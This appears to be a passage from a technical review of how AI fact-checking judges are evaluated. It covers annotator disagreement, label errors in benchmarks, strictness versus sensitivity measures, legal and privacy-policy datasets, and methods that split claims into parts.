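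Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, found that words such as "not", "every" and "most", which change what a sentence implies, explain little of why some items divide annotators more than others. Choi used software to flag claims containing such words in the 3,113 ChaosNLI items. Annotators disagreed somewhat more about the flagged claims, but mistakes by the software could account for most of that difference. The flags explained only 3.3% to 3.6% of the variation between items, and a fuller set of 20 grammatical features explained about 5%. Where annotators had given reasons, they cited logical conflicts about as often for unflagged claims as for flagged ones.

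Searching for logical words is therefore a poor way to predict which claims will divide readers. This result may not fully apply to contracts, because the software ignored conditional sentences and every item already had low agreement.

### Do models' probabilities match the split?

A model assigns a probability to each possible verdict, so an ideal model might put 50% on "supported" and 50% on "not settled" for the parachute claim. Nie and colleagues tested nine older models by measuring the distance between each model's probabilities and the human answers, with 0 meaning a perfect match. On the MNLI items, two separate groups of 100 people were 0.07 apart. Giving all three verdicts equal probability scored 0.30, and all nine models did slightly worse.

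*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that newer models beat a baseline that gives every answer equal probability, and that larger models came closer to the human answers. But the models' answers were still much further from people's than the answers from two groups of people were from each other.

The researchers also inspected 40 MNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B had supposedly got wrong, and found some room for interpretation in all 40. That standard is easy to meet, and they noticed similar doubts about answers scored as correct. A firmer test is to replace the old labels with the majority of the 100 new answers. On the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, that raised the model's accuracy from 64% to 70%, so it still differed from the majority on 30% of items.

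Reasoning helps in a limited way. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested seven open reasoning models on three datasets. Reasoning brought the models' probabilities closer to the human answers in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers then gave each model reasoning written by other models. On the MNLI items, the choice of reasoning text explained 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in distance from the human answers, while the model reading the text explained 83% of the variation in distance. The reasoning therefore determined which verdict got the highest probability, but how probability was spread across the verdicts depended mostly on the model. A model's confidence is thus weak evidence that people would agree with its verdict, at least for open models of this size.

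### Bad labels in 14 benchmarks

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for bad labels in tests closer to document checking. They took 1,749 claims, each with a source document, from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Reading everything by hand would have been slow, so they used models to narrow the search:

1. Four leading models judged every claim and explained their verdicts. For 40% of the claims, at least one model disagreed with the label.
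2. Another model checked whether those explanations were complete, coherent and faithful to the document. This left 344 claims.
3. Two people examined each of the 344, with the model's explanation in front of them.

They concluded that 117 labels were wrong (6.7% of the full set), 159 claims were ambiguous (9.1%), and the model had made a clear mistake on only 68. In one ambiguous case, accepting the claim required knowing that "the Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Other claims were ambiguous because context was missing, the wording had several readings, or it was unclear whether 1,000 is close enough to 1,000.3.

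Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous claims changed the ranking of the models. These are the top five of the nine that the researchers ranked, scored by the average of the F1 for each verdict:

| Model | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
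| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for fact-checking, had apparently beaten o1, but the cleaned data put it more than four points behind.

Some of that reversal may come from how the researchers cleaned the data. They could correct or remove a claim only if at least one of four leading general-purpose models had disagreed with its label. Other general-purpose models probably tend to disagree with the same labels, so the cleaning would raise their scores more than MiniCheck's. The researchers left those four models out of the ranking, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

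As Seo and colleagues warn, the combined 16% isn't an estimate for fact-checking benchmarks in general. They had already used a model to discard about 42% of the statements it examined as unverifiable, and they never checked the labels that all four models agreed with.

### Is nit-picking just label noise?

Label noise may explain much of the apparent nit-picking. When annotators accept a claim too generously and a careful model rejects it, the scorer records a false rejection. The headphones item fits this explanation, as does the PolicyLR claim about cookies, where the researchers decided that GPT-4o had been right. People do miss things that models catch. For example, GPT-5 found inconsistencies in FIND's papers that their authors had overlooked.

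Noisy labels can just as easily make a correct acceptance look false. In another ChaosNLI item, a man sees Adrin cocking a pair of pistols, and the claim is that he saw Adrin preparing to fire. The original label was "not settled", but 94 of the 100 new annotators accepted the claim.

Labeling errors can explain an excess of false rejections only if "supported" labels are wrong more often than "not supported" labels. Suppose a judge makes no mistakes, but 8% of the "supported" labels and 3% of the "not supported" labels are wrong. The judge will seem to falsely reject 8% of the claims labeled "supported" and falsely accept 3% of those labeled "not supported". If 5% of each kind of label were wrong, both error rates would seem to be 5%.

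The evidence is mixed on which verdict the label noise favors. In the data from Weber-Genzel and colleagues, annotators later rejected 20% of their own "supported" labels and 12% of their others, which would produce extra false rejections.

In the 14 benchmarks, by contrast, most of the wrong labels were "not supported". Before the cleaning, 876 claims were labelled "supported" and 873 "not supported". (These are the sums of the paper's rows; its printed totals are 872 and 869.) Afterwards there were 897 and 693. The number of "supported" labels rose by 21, even though some of the ambiguous claims that were removed may have had that label. Corrections to "supported" must therefore have outnumbered corrections to "not supported" by at least 21, so at least 69 of the 117 wrong labels had been "not supported". If a model correctly accepted one of those claims, its answer would have been scored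 as a false acceptance.

The original labels for the ambiguous claims were similarly skewed. According to the published percentages, o1 accepted about 86% of these claims but scored only 9.4 out of 100 against the labels, so most of the labels must have been "not supported". With nine worked examples in its prompt, o1 accepted only about 60%, so its strictness on disputed claims was evidently easy to change.

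This result has its own bias, because lenient models tend to expose labels that are too strict and miss those that are too generous. If all four models and the annotators wrongly accepted the same claim, nobody rechecked it. Still, the benchmarks don't support the idea that label noise generally makes models look too strict.

Label errors are a more plausible explanation for the extra false rejections in PolicyLR. Its false claims were the opposites of statements that moderators had approved. If a moderator approved a statement that the policy left open, the "supported" label was wrong, but the label on the opposite claim was still right. Such errors therefore add false rejections but no false acceptances. When GPT-4o had the volunteers' excerpt, its false rejection rate was only about 4 percentage points above its overall false acceptance rate. Moderators could quite possibly have wrongly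 approved about 4% of the claims labeled true, which would be enough to close that gap.

The results of Song and colleagues (2024), who turned each question into two opposite statements, are harder to explain by noise. If the answer key has a question backwards, a perfect judge will be marked as making one false rejection and one false acceptance, so backwards answers can't explain why all three models made more false rejections than false acceptances. Questions that the passage leaves open could explain some of the difference, because a careful judge would reject both statements and be marked as making one false rejection. We can't tell from the error rates how many such questions there were.

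The strongest evidence against the noise explanation comes from experiments that changed only the answer format. When Braun changed the options to "yes" and "no" in the English test, GPT-4o shifted towards the negative option. The questions and their labels stayed the same, so bad labels can't have caused the shift. On the Saudi policies, human error accounted for four of the 66 disagreements, so it explains little of GPT-5's strictness there.

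Label noise therefore explains some individual false rejections, and perhaps most of the excess in a dataset like PolicyLR. It doesn't explain why the same model becomes stricter when the wording of the answers changes.

### What would settle the question

To settle how much nit-picking is real, a dataset would need several competent readers for each claim, including people experienced with contracts when the documents are contracts. Five readers are enough to expose many slips but too few to tell a 60–40 split from a 40–60 one. Each reader should write down a reason and the passages that support it, then review everyone's reasons with names removed, as in *VariErr NLI*. The review would show whether a dissenter had missed a clause or had a defensible reading.

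Claims that readers still disagree about after the review should go into a separate category, with the votes attached. Researchers could then compare false rejections with false acceptances on only the claims that readers agree about. If false rejections were still more common, the model would really be too strict. On the disputed claims, researchers could compare how often the model accepts with how often people do. If half of readers accept each disputed claim and the model accepts only a tenth of those claims, the model is stricter than the readers, even if each of its rejections is defensible.

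The dataset's makers should also recheck a random sample of labels, including ones that match every model's verdict, because checking only the labels that differ from a model's verdict would miss mistakes the models share.

All this takes a lot of time. The four annotators of *VariErr NLI* each spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or about 164 hours between them, for 500 items that were mostly a sentence or two long.

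## How the errors are measured

Even when every reference label is right, two judges with the same accuracy can differ in whether they err mainly by rejecting true claims or by accepting false ones. In Hooda and colleagues' test on privacy policies, GPT-4o was right about 89% of the time. It rejected 204 of 1,300 true claims and accepted 76 of 1,222 false ones. A judge with those two error rates swapped would have had about the same accuracy but accepted false claims two and a half times as often as GPT-4o did.

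### Two rates and their average

To see the difference, researchers score supported and unsupported claims separately:

- The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of supported claims that the judge accepts.
- The *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects.
- *Balanced accuracy* is the average of these rates, (TPR + TNR) / 2.

GPT-4o's TPR was 1,096 / 1,300 = 0.843 and its TNR was 1,146 / 1,222 = 0.938, so its balanced accuracy was 0.89.

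Ordinary accuracy also depends on the share of claims that are supported. If 950 out of 1,000 claims were supported, a judge with GPT-4o's error rates would make about 152 errors, and a judge with the rates for supported and unsupported claims swapped would make about 67. A judge that answered "yes" every time without reading anything would make only 50, so it would have the highest accuracy of the three but a balanced accuracy of only 0.5.

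*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends the measure for this reason, and warns that accuracy and F1 can lead developers to pick the wrong judge when one kind of claim is rare. But balanced accuracy doesn't show which of a judge's two error rates is higher. GPT-4o scores 0.89, and a judge with the same two error rates swapped would also score 0.89.

### Sensitivity and strictness

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes". To apply it here, we assume that the judge gives each claim an internal score for how well supported it seems, and accepts the claim if the score is above a cut-off. We also assume that the scores of supported claims form a bell curve, and that the scores of unsupported claims form another of the same width, lower on the scale.

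*Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the centers of the curves, in standard deviations. The strictness score, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the curves up to the cut-off. If FPR is the false positive rate, or 1 − TNR, then

d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −[z(TPR) + z(FPR)] / 2,

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A positive c means that the judge leans towards "no".

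For GPT-4o, z(0.843) is 1.007 and z(0.062) is −1.538, so d′ is about 2.5 and c is about +0.27. Swapping the error rates leaves d′ unchanged and changes c to about −0.27.

In nearly half of GPT-4o's false rejections, the search had failed to supply the supporting excerpt. Counting only the claims whose excerpt was retrieved raises the TPR to 0.897 and, if the FPR stays the same, lowers c from +0.27 to about +0.14. So roughly half of GPT-4o's apparent strictness came from missing text. The calculation also assumes that the scores follow bell curves, and c can shift if they don't.

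### Equal scores, opposite errors

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, found near-mirror images among real judges. They re-evaluated five judges on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of datasets in which people have marked whether a document supports each claim. The last two columns below follow from their error rates:

| Dataset and judge | False rejections | False acceptances | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
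|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA: GPT-4 Turbo | 31.5% | 46.9% | 60.8% | 0.56 | −0.20 |
| ExpertQA: MiniCheck 7B | 46.8% | 33.2% | 60.0% | 0.51 | +0.18 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum: GPT-4 Turbo | 3.7% | 59.3% | 68.5% | 1.55 | −1.01 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum: MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 25.1% | 37.3% | 68.8% | 1.00 | −0.17 |

On ExpertQA, a set of long answers to specialists' questions, the judges were about equally poor at telling supported claims from unsupported ones, but GPT-4 Turbo leaned towards "yes" and MiniCheck 7B towards "no". These two had almost the same average balanced accuracy across all the datasets. Yet on 5 of the 14 datasets, the two agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them called unsupported.

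On the interview summaries in TofuEval-MediaSum, GPT-4 Turbo separated supported from unsupported claims better than MiniCheck-RoBERTa but accepted far too many claims. Balanced accuracy does not show this difference. If the bell-curve assumption holds, moving each judge's cut-off to the midpoint would raise GPT-4 Turbo's balanced accuracy to about 78% and leave MiniCheck-RoBERTa's at about 69%. A stricter prompt might therefore have helped GPT-4 Turbo a lot.

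Strictness matters most when people use a judge to estimate how often a system makes unsupported claims. For one summarizer, human annotators marked 19% of claims as unsupported, while GPT-4 Turbo marked 6% and MiniCheck-RoBERTa 31%. The gap was wider for whole summaries, which fail if even one claim is unsupported. Human annotators failed 49% of them, GPT-4 Turbo 19% and MiniCheck-RoBERTa 79%.

In principle, anyone who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. If the true share of supported claims is p, the judge accepts a share

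q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR,

and solving for p gives

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If a judge with GPT-4o's rates from the privacy test accepts 70% of claims, the estimated share of claims that are supported is (0.70 − 0.062) / (0.843 − 0.062), or about 82%.

The denominator equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. It is also the fraction of a real difference between two systems that shows up in the measured results, which is the best argument for using balanced accuracy. Here it is 0.78, so a real gap of 10 percentage points would show up as 7.8 points.

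All this assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same from one system to the next, but they often change. When Godbole and Jia estimated MiniCheck 7B's error rates on one system's output and used them to correct its results for others, the average error fell from 14.4 to 7.2 points on one dataset but rose from 3.9 to 15.3 on another. Choosing the cut-off that best reproduced the human count for one system worked on all four datasets they tried, while choosing the one with the best balanced accuracy made the estimates worse.

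### Pairs of true and false claims

A model can judge a claim correctly just by leaning towards "yes" or "no". *One Thousand and One Pairs* introduced NoCha, a test that gives no credit for this. Readers of 67 novels, nearly all published in 2023 or 2024, wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, one true and one false, that differ in one detail. In a pair about *The Tainted Cup*, the true claim is that a character called Nusis can't work out what kind of portal a key opens, and the false one is that she can. The model sees the whole book and one claim at a time. It gets credit for a pair only if it judges both claims correctly, so random guessing scores 25%.

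People find the task easy. New readers of six of the books agreed with 148 of 152 labels. GPT-4o, the best of the models in the original test, got 55.8% of pairs right. The published totals for each type of claim make it possible to work out what happened on the others:

| Model | Both right | Accepted both | Rejected both | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 22% | 20% | 2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49% | 33% | 15% | 3% |
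| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 14% | 42% | 2% |
| GPT-4o with five retrieved excerpts | 28% | 5% | 62% | 4% |

The models almost never got a pair backwards. When they failed, they usually gave the same verdict on two claims that can't both be true, and which verdict depended on the model. (The models covered different numbers of pairs, because some books were too long for some of them.)

Some of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rejections were overly literal. One true claim described a "benevolent" ghost that plays music to cheer up the heroine. Claude agreed with the rest of the claim but rejected it because the novel never states outright that the ghost is entirely benevolent. The NoCha prompt may have encouraged this, since it tells models to answer "false" if any part of a statement is false.

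The number of excerpts retrieved had a larger effect. With five excerpts, GPT-4o accepted 34% of the true claims and rejected 90% of the false ones. With 50, it accepted 66% and rejected 80%. Its c fell from +0.85 to +0.21 for the same model and claims. A developer who saw only the first result might waste time rewriting the prompt to make the model less strict.

*CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, early 2025) reported a top NoCha score of 67.4%, by OpenAI's o1-preview. That score is a poor guide to current models, which do well on other long-document tests. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, which requires models to combine information from documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, Kimi K3 leads with 88.7%. But *LongNovel* (2026) found that smaller open models, of up to 32 billion parameters, were still weak at spotting unsupported statements in summaries of novels.

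Pham and colleagues also showed that it matters who writes the claims. They had models write pairs of claims from chapter outlines and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. Its score on new pairs of this kind rose from 28% to 76%, but its score on NoCha rose only from 17% to 32%. They suspect that human readers write claims about details that an outline leaves out.

### Scoring the evidence and the reasons

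A model can reach the right verdict from the wrong passage, so some tests also score the evidence it cites. Annotators mark the passages that support or contradict each claim, and the model has to cite them. Recall is the share of marked passages that the model cites, and precision is the share of its citations that are marked.

Precision is harder to interpret than recall. In Hooda and colleagues' test, GPT-4o usually cited the volunteers' excerpt when it was available, but it cited other segments too. Assuming each excerpt sat in a single segment, only about 40% of GPT-4o's citations matched the volunteers' excerpts. Many of the other citations may have been good evidence, since the volunteers had no reason to mark every relevant passage.

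People can also check the explanation a model gives for its verdict. Three NoCha researchers did this for books they had read, looking only at claims the models had judged correctly. Errors appeared in 17% of Claude 3 Opus's explanations, 22% of GPT-4o's and 66% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's. GPT-4o, for example, correctly rejected a claim about who helped to dispose of a body, but supported its verdict with a partly invented quotation. Pair accuracy reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a model can judge both claims correctly for bad reasons.

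For a claim with several parts, a score can also show which parts the document supports. In *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, Cattan, Roit and colleagues turn each relation in a sentence into a short question and answer. "A man died of measles" becomes "Who died? A man" and "How did someone die? From measles". In their example, a news article supports only the first answer, because doctors had not yet established the cause of death. For 27% of the verbs and similar words they examined, the source supported some of the relations but not others.

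The percentage depends on the size of the pieces. One faulty summary scored 7 out of 12 under this method and 1 out of 5 under two coarser ones, so scores are comparable only between systems that split claims the same way.

### Changing the input

Researchers can also isolate an error by changing one thing and seeing whether the verdict changes. The clearest example is giving a model either the whole document or only the decisive passages. Four of the books in NoCha are short-story collections, so its researchers could test claims about a story with and without the rest of the book. Adding the rest lowered Claude 3 Opus's pair accuracy by as much as 44.5 points, while the Gemini models' accuracy held up fairly well. The claims were the same each time, so their difficulty can't explain the drop.

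A model that sees too little text at once can reject claims that the full document supports. Godbole and Jia had MiniCheck 7B read documents in chunks of 500 tokens and accept a claim if any chunk supported it. On a set of Wikipedia claims, false rejections rose from 16% to 36%, while false acceptances fell from 14% to 10%. Verdicts tended to change from "supported" to "not supported" when the claim's words were spread over several chunks, which suggests that no single chunk contained all the evidence.

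Planting an error in a document, as FIND and CLAUSE do, gives the tester a label that is almost certainly right. But the test also needs unaltered documents, or a model that objects to everything will get a perfect score. In Dilmegani's *VELC-Bench*, models check claims about company figures, such as quarterly revenue. Half of the claims are correct, and the other half give a figure that is off by 8% to 25%. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 used search tools on a file of 850,000 tokens and correctly judged 90% of the correct claims and 94% of the altered ones.

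Dilmegani attributes the gap to the greater difficulty of confirming a figure, but the test had 50 claims of each kind, so the gap is a difference of two claims. A result of 90% on 50 claims has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The test also covers only finding and comparing numbers, so it can't show whether a model would misread an exception.

Repeating or rewording the question measures how stable a verdict is. Repeating a whole test likewise measures how stable its scores are. If two prompts differ by three points on one run each, and repeated runs of the same prompt also differ by three points, the comparison doesn't show that either prompt is better.

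### Legal and policy datasets

Koreeda and Manning's ContractNLI is the closest match to the task of checking a contract. Annotators compared 607 non-disclosure agreements with the same 17 claims, such as that the recipient may share confidential information with some of its employees. They labeled each claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned, and marked the evidence for the first two labels. The dataset can show when a model labels a claim as contradicted though the agreement doesn't mention it, and when a model gives the right label but cites the wrong evidence. Its main weakness is that the claims are the same for every agreement, so a model trained on it can learn what such agreements usually contain.

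LegalBench, a large 2023 collection of legal tests, includes several yes-or-no tasks, mostly on short texts. One asks whether a description of a privacy-policy clause is correct, and another asks whether US tax law supports a statement about a taxpayer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *LegalDrill* that GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.98 on questions about consumer contracts but only 0.67 on the privacy task, where its F1 was 0.30.

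The F1 scores on the tax task are hard to interpret. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.81, while Qwen3 30B had an accuracy of 0.86 and an F1 of 0.43. If F1 were calculated for the "yes" answers, "yes" would have to be correct for at least 36% of the questions given GPT-4o's scores, but for at most 19% given Qwen3's. Both models answered the same questions, so the F1 must measure something else. A table of false rejections and false acceptances would have avoided this ambiguity.

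Newer models have done fairly well on whole privacy policies. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with six older programs, mainly on the policies of ten popular apps. PolicyLint, one of the older programs, reported five contradictions, all of which the researchers judged to be false alarms. The language models found many more real ones. But nobody had a complete list of the contradictions in these policies, so the researchers couldn't measure how many the models missed.

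Aryal and colleagues measured misses by comparing the models' labels with OPP-115, a set of 115 expert-annotated policies. For data shared with third parties, the models' average precision was 91.4% and their recall was 70.8%. For data the company collects, the figures were 81.8% and 70.9%. The models missed about three in ten of the items the experts had marked, which is similar to how often human annotators differ. Some of these misses may be errors in the experts' labels. When Hooda and colleagues examined their own system's errors on data retention in OPP-115, they found that most were annotation mistakes.

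#### Judging compliance with the EU AI Act

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tests a less clear-cut judgement, whether technical documentation shows that an AI system complies with the EU AI Act. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 120 excerpts of documentation for fictional systems, such as a program that scores loan applicants. Some of the systems break a particular article of the Act. Three people with legal training rated each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely), and ten models did the same.

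Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts, rating all but seven excerpts within one point of their median. Other models were too lenient. OpenAI's o3-mini rated 54.2% of excerpts higher than the median expert did and only 1.7% lower.

These ratings also show the difference between sensitivity and strictness. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were about equally good at ranking the excerpts by compliance, with rank correlations with the experts of 0.842 and 0.838 (1 would be a perfect match). But GPT-4o's ratings were 0.46 points too high on average, while GPT-5's were 0.07 too low, so GPT-5 agreed better with the experts overall. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical", it became less lenient but did worse on all their other measures, so the instruction evidently changed more than the model's strictness.

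The experts didn't always agree with one another, so their ratings weren't a fixed standard. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Much of the disagreement came from one unusually strict expert and one unusually lenient one, and leaving both out would raise alpha to 0.786. On one excerpt about credit scoring, the ratings were 1, 5 and 5. The experts could also look things up, while the models had only the excerpt, a description of the system and the article.

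#### What the legal tests leave out

*The Measurement Gap in the Automation of EU Law* (Finck, 2026) argues that no existing benchmark tests doctrinal reasoning, the interpretation of law that Finck considers the core of legal practice. She thinks most tests measure supporting tasks of the kind paralegals do. She considers this a legal problem as well as a scientific one, because the AI Act requires "appropriate accuracy" from high-risk AI systems used in the courts, and she argues that the phrase can have no practical meaning until someone can measure doctrinal reasoning.

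ContractNLI and the privacy datasets fit Finck's description, because they mostly test whether a model can tell what a text says. AIReg-Bench is a partial counterexample, since deciding whether a safeguard satisfies a broadly worded article takes some interpretation. But it scores models only by comparing their ratings with the experts', so a model that gives a 2 for a bad legal reason gets full credit if the experts also gave a 2. The experts wrote down their reasons, and grading the models' reasons against them would come closer to what Finck wants.

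A better benchmark wouldn't settle what "appropriate" means, though. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) notes that there were no adopted standards, guidelines or case law on the question, and argues that choosing a measure and balancing it against others are partly value judgements. If one court used a model with GPT-4o's error rates and another used a model with those two rates swapped, both could report a balanced accuracy of 0.89, but they would be unfair to different people.

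### What most claim-checking tests exercise

Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch, in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, studied what kind of reasoning the usual benchmarks require. They had GPT-4o mini explain its verdicts on 30,400 items from LLM-AggreFact and kept the 24,100 explanations whose verdict matched the reference label. From a hand review of 1,000, they identified six ways of reaching a verdict:

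- finding a passage that directly states or contradicts the claim
- recognizing something that the text implies
- noticing that the text lacks the information
- combining several pieces of information
- noticing that the claim is broader or narrower than the text
- checking a sequence of steps

Finding a direct match was by far the most common task. Checking a sequence of steps was rare, needed for at most about 0.9% of the items in any dataset. The datasets otherwise differed greatly. About half the items in one set of news summaries required combining information, and the share that depended on missing information ranged from under 1% to over 70%. A high average score on the collection may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model would handle a definition on page 40 of a long document.

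Godbole and Jia similarly found that, in summaries and long answers, their judges caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared the most wording with the document. The judges also tended to reject supported claims that shared little wording with it.

Rao and Callison-Burch then trained a small verifier on the explanations and sorted its errors by field:

| Field | Most common error | Next most common |
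|---|---|---|
| General claims | Accepting a claim because of shared words (5.3% of all items) | Failing to combine information (4.6% of all items) |
| Scientific claims | Overcautiousness (41.4% of errors) | Confusion over negation or time (32.8% of errors) |
| Mathematical claims | Wrong arithmetic (43.2% of errors) | Overcautiousness (25.0% of errors) |

The percentages for general claims are shares of all items, while the others are shares of errors, so they can't be compared directly. Their order within each field still shows which errors were most common there. The verifier was overcautious when it rejected a claim about what the "1,000 genomes project" makes possible because the document didn't mention the number of genomes. Making this verifier less literal would help with scientific claims, but it could easily make it less accurate on general ones, where its main fault was accepting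 unsupported claims.

The verifier has only 1 billion parameters, so its errors are weak evidence about those of a leading model. Filtering may also have skewed the finding about direct matches. Rao and Callison-Burch dropped about 21% of the items because GPT-4o mini disagreed with the reference label. Some of those labels were probably wrong, but GPT-4o mini misjudged the other items, which probably needed more than matching. Dropping those items would make the benchmarks look easier than they are. The exact share of direct matches is also unclear, because the published count of 27,988 is larger than the number of explanations.

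Their recommendations don't depend on the exact share. They want more items that require combining sentences or doing calculations, more false claims that reuse the document's wording, and separate scores for each field. They also suggest a separate label for claims that the document only partly supports.

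## Splitting the judgement into steps

To label a claim as partly supported, a system has to know which parts the document supports, so many systems check the parts separately. They split the claim into elementary claims that each state one fact, find passages for each, judge each against its passages, and combine the verdicts by a rule. For example, the claim "the company will notify users of a data breach by email within 72 hours" might become:

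- The company will notify users of a data breach.
- The notice will come by email.
- The notice will come within 72 hours.

If the policy promises notice within 72 hours but doesn't mention email, the system finds two supported parts and one that is not settled.

### Splitting the claim

Splitting a claim into parts can prevent some false acceptances. *CREDENCE* (2026), which describes a method for splitting claims, notes that a model can accept a three-part claim because the evidence for two parts is strong, even though the evidence contradicts the third.

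The main risk of splitting a claim is losing a qualifier. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives an example in which John Smith, on a podcast about electric vehicles, argues for government regulation. If the elementary claim is "John Smith supports government regulations", a search might find that he opposes regulating AI, and the judge would reject the claim. Similarly, if the claim about a contract is that the supplier may subcontract with the buyer's consent, splitting off the consent leaves the claim that the supplier may subcontract, which looks false.

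The prompt in *TriQua* (2026) is meant to prevent this by keeping times, places and conditions attached to the fact they qualify. Metropolitansky and Larson's system also sets a sentence aside if the context doesn't settle what it means. It set aside up to 5.4% of sentences, depending on the model.

There is also no obvious place to stop splitting. "California and New York banned plastic bags" contains the claim that California banned them, which contains the claim that California exists. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) examined cases where splitting had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and found missing context, vague references such as "his", needless fragments and changed meanings. Having a model review and redo the splits raised balanced accuracy on one set of chatbot answers from 57.9% to 67.0%. But the same judge had scored 65.3% without splitting, so most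 of the gain was accuracy that splitting had lost.

### Finding passages and judging each part

Searching separately for each part of a claim can find evidence that a search for the whole claim would miss, but it can also miss a cue that doesn't resemble any of the parts. If the breach policy says elsewhere that "we may wait where the police ask us to", all three searches could fail to find it.

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of passages matters. They split 399 rumors from Twitter into 1,169 parts, and people marked the evidence for each part in news articles. Qwen3 14B, an open model, then judged the rumors that had turned out true or false. Its F1 was 0.564 on unsplit rumors, 0.627 when each part came with its own evidence, and 0.587 when the prompt repeated all the evidence after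 every part.

In both split conditions, however, the researchers also told the model whether each part was true. Without those labels, matched evidence did not clearly improve on not splitting. F1 was slightly worse, at 0.549, and balanced accuracy was slightly better.

In practice, a model has to label the parts itself. When Qwen did so on a smaller test set, the final F1 was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. A second model was much worse at judging the parts but answered "unverified" more than twice as often as Qwen. With matched evidence, its labels led to nearly the same final F1, 0.584. Akhter and colleagues conclude that abstaining does less harm than guessing wrongly. That seems plausible, but the second model's results varied widely between runs.

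Some systems split the document instead of the claim. In *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) used a model to judge a claim against each sentence of a contract separately. In one version, they showed the model the sentences that most strongly supported and contradicted the claim together, which lets it compare a rule with its exception. The method works less well when no single sentence supports or contradicts the claim, as with the three passages needed to show that a German subsidiary may use some software.

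### Combining the verdicts

The choice of rule can decide the outcome. For the breach claim, with two parts supported and the email part not settled, four common rules give four different answers:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Every part must hold | Not supported |
| The worst verdict wins | Not settled |
| Score the share of supported parts | 67% |
| Majority vote | Supported |

*CREDENCE* describes the worst-verdict rule, under which a claim is contradicted if any part of it is contradicted, and otherwise unsettled if any part is unsettled. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (2022) instead converts the share of supported parts into one of six labels, so a claim with 67% of its parts supported would be labelled "mostly true". The paper notes that this can produce the wrong label because some parts are irrelevant to the claim.

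Requiring every part to hold follows the traditional definition of support, but it makes the judge stricter. Suppose the document supports all five parts of a claim and the judge falsely rejects each part 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the judge accepts all five parts with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77,

so it falsely rejects about 23% of such claims. To bring that down to 5%, it could falsely reject only about 1% of parts. The overall rate would be lower if the errors tended to fall on the same claims.

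Splitting the claim makes false acceptances rarer. If one of the five parts is unsupported, and the judge accepts unsupported parts 10% of the time and supported parts 95% of the time, it accepts the whole claim 0.10 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 8% of the time.

The effect reverses when one supported part is enough, as in "at least one of the five subsidiaries may use the software". If none of them may, and the judge falsely accepts each part 5% of the time, it falsely accepts the whole claim about 23% of the time. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) reports a related pattern in multiple-choice questions, where one wrong judgement could change the result for an "and" option but often did not for an "or" option.

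*TRUST Agents* (2026) handles both kinds of claim by writing the claim as a logical formula and carrying any uncertainty through to the result. If the software can't read the formula, it falls back on a majority vote, which would accept the breach claim despite the missing email.

Hu and colleagues used a more lenient rule, the harmonic mean of the parts' scores, because taking the lowest score makes the verdict depend on a single possible error. If four parts score 0.95 and the fifth is doubtful, scoring 0.30, the harmonic mean is 5 / (4/0.95 + 1/0.30) ≈ 0.66, and the claim passes their cut-off of 0.5. If the fifth part is clearly unsupported, scoring 0.10, the mean falls to 0.35 and the claim fails.

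### Whether splitting improves the verdict

Hu and colleagues describe the trade-off with a simple model. Splitting helps if

A(part) × (1 − E) > A(whole) × (1 − e),

where A is the judge's accuracy on a text of that complexity, e is the chance that a single search misleads it, and E is the combined chance of an error in the splitting or in any of the searches. A weak judge has more to gain because its accuracy drops faster as claims get more complex.

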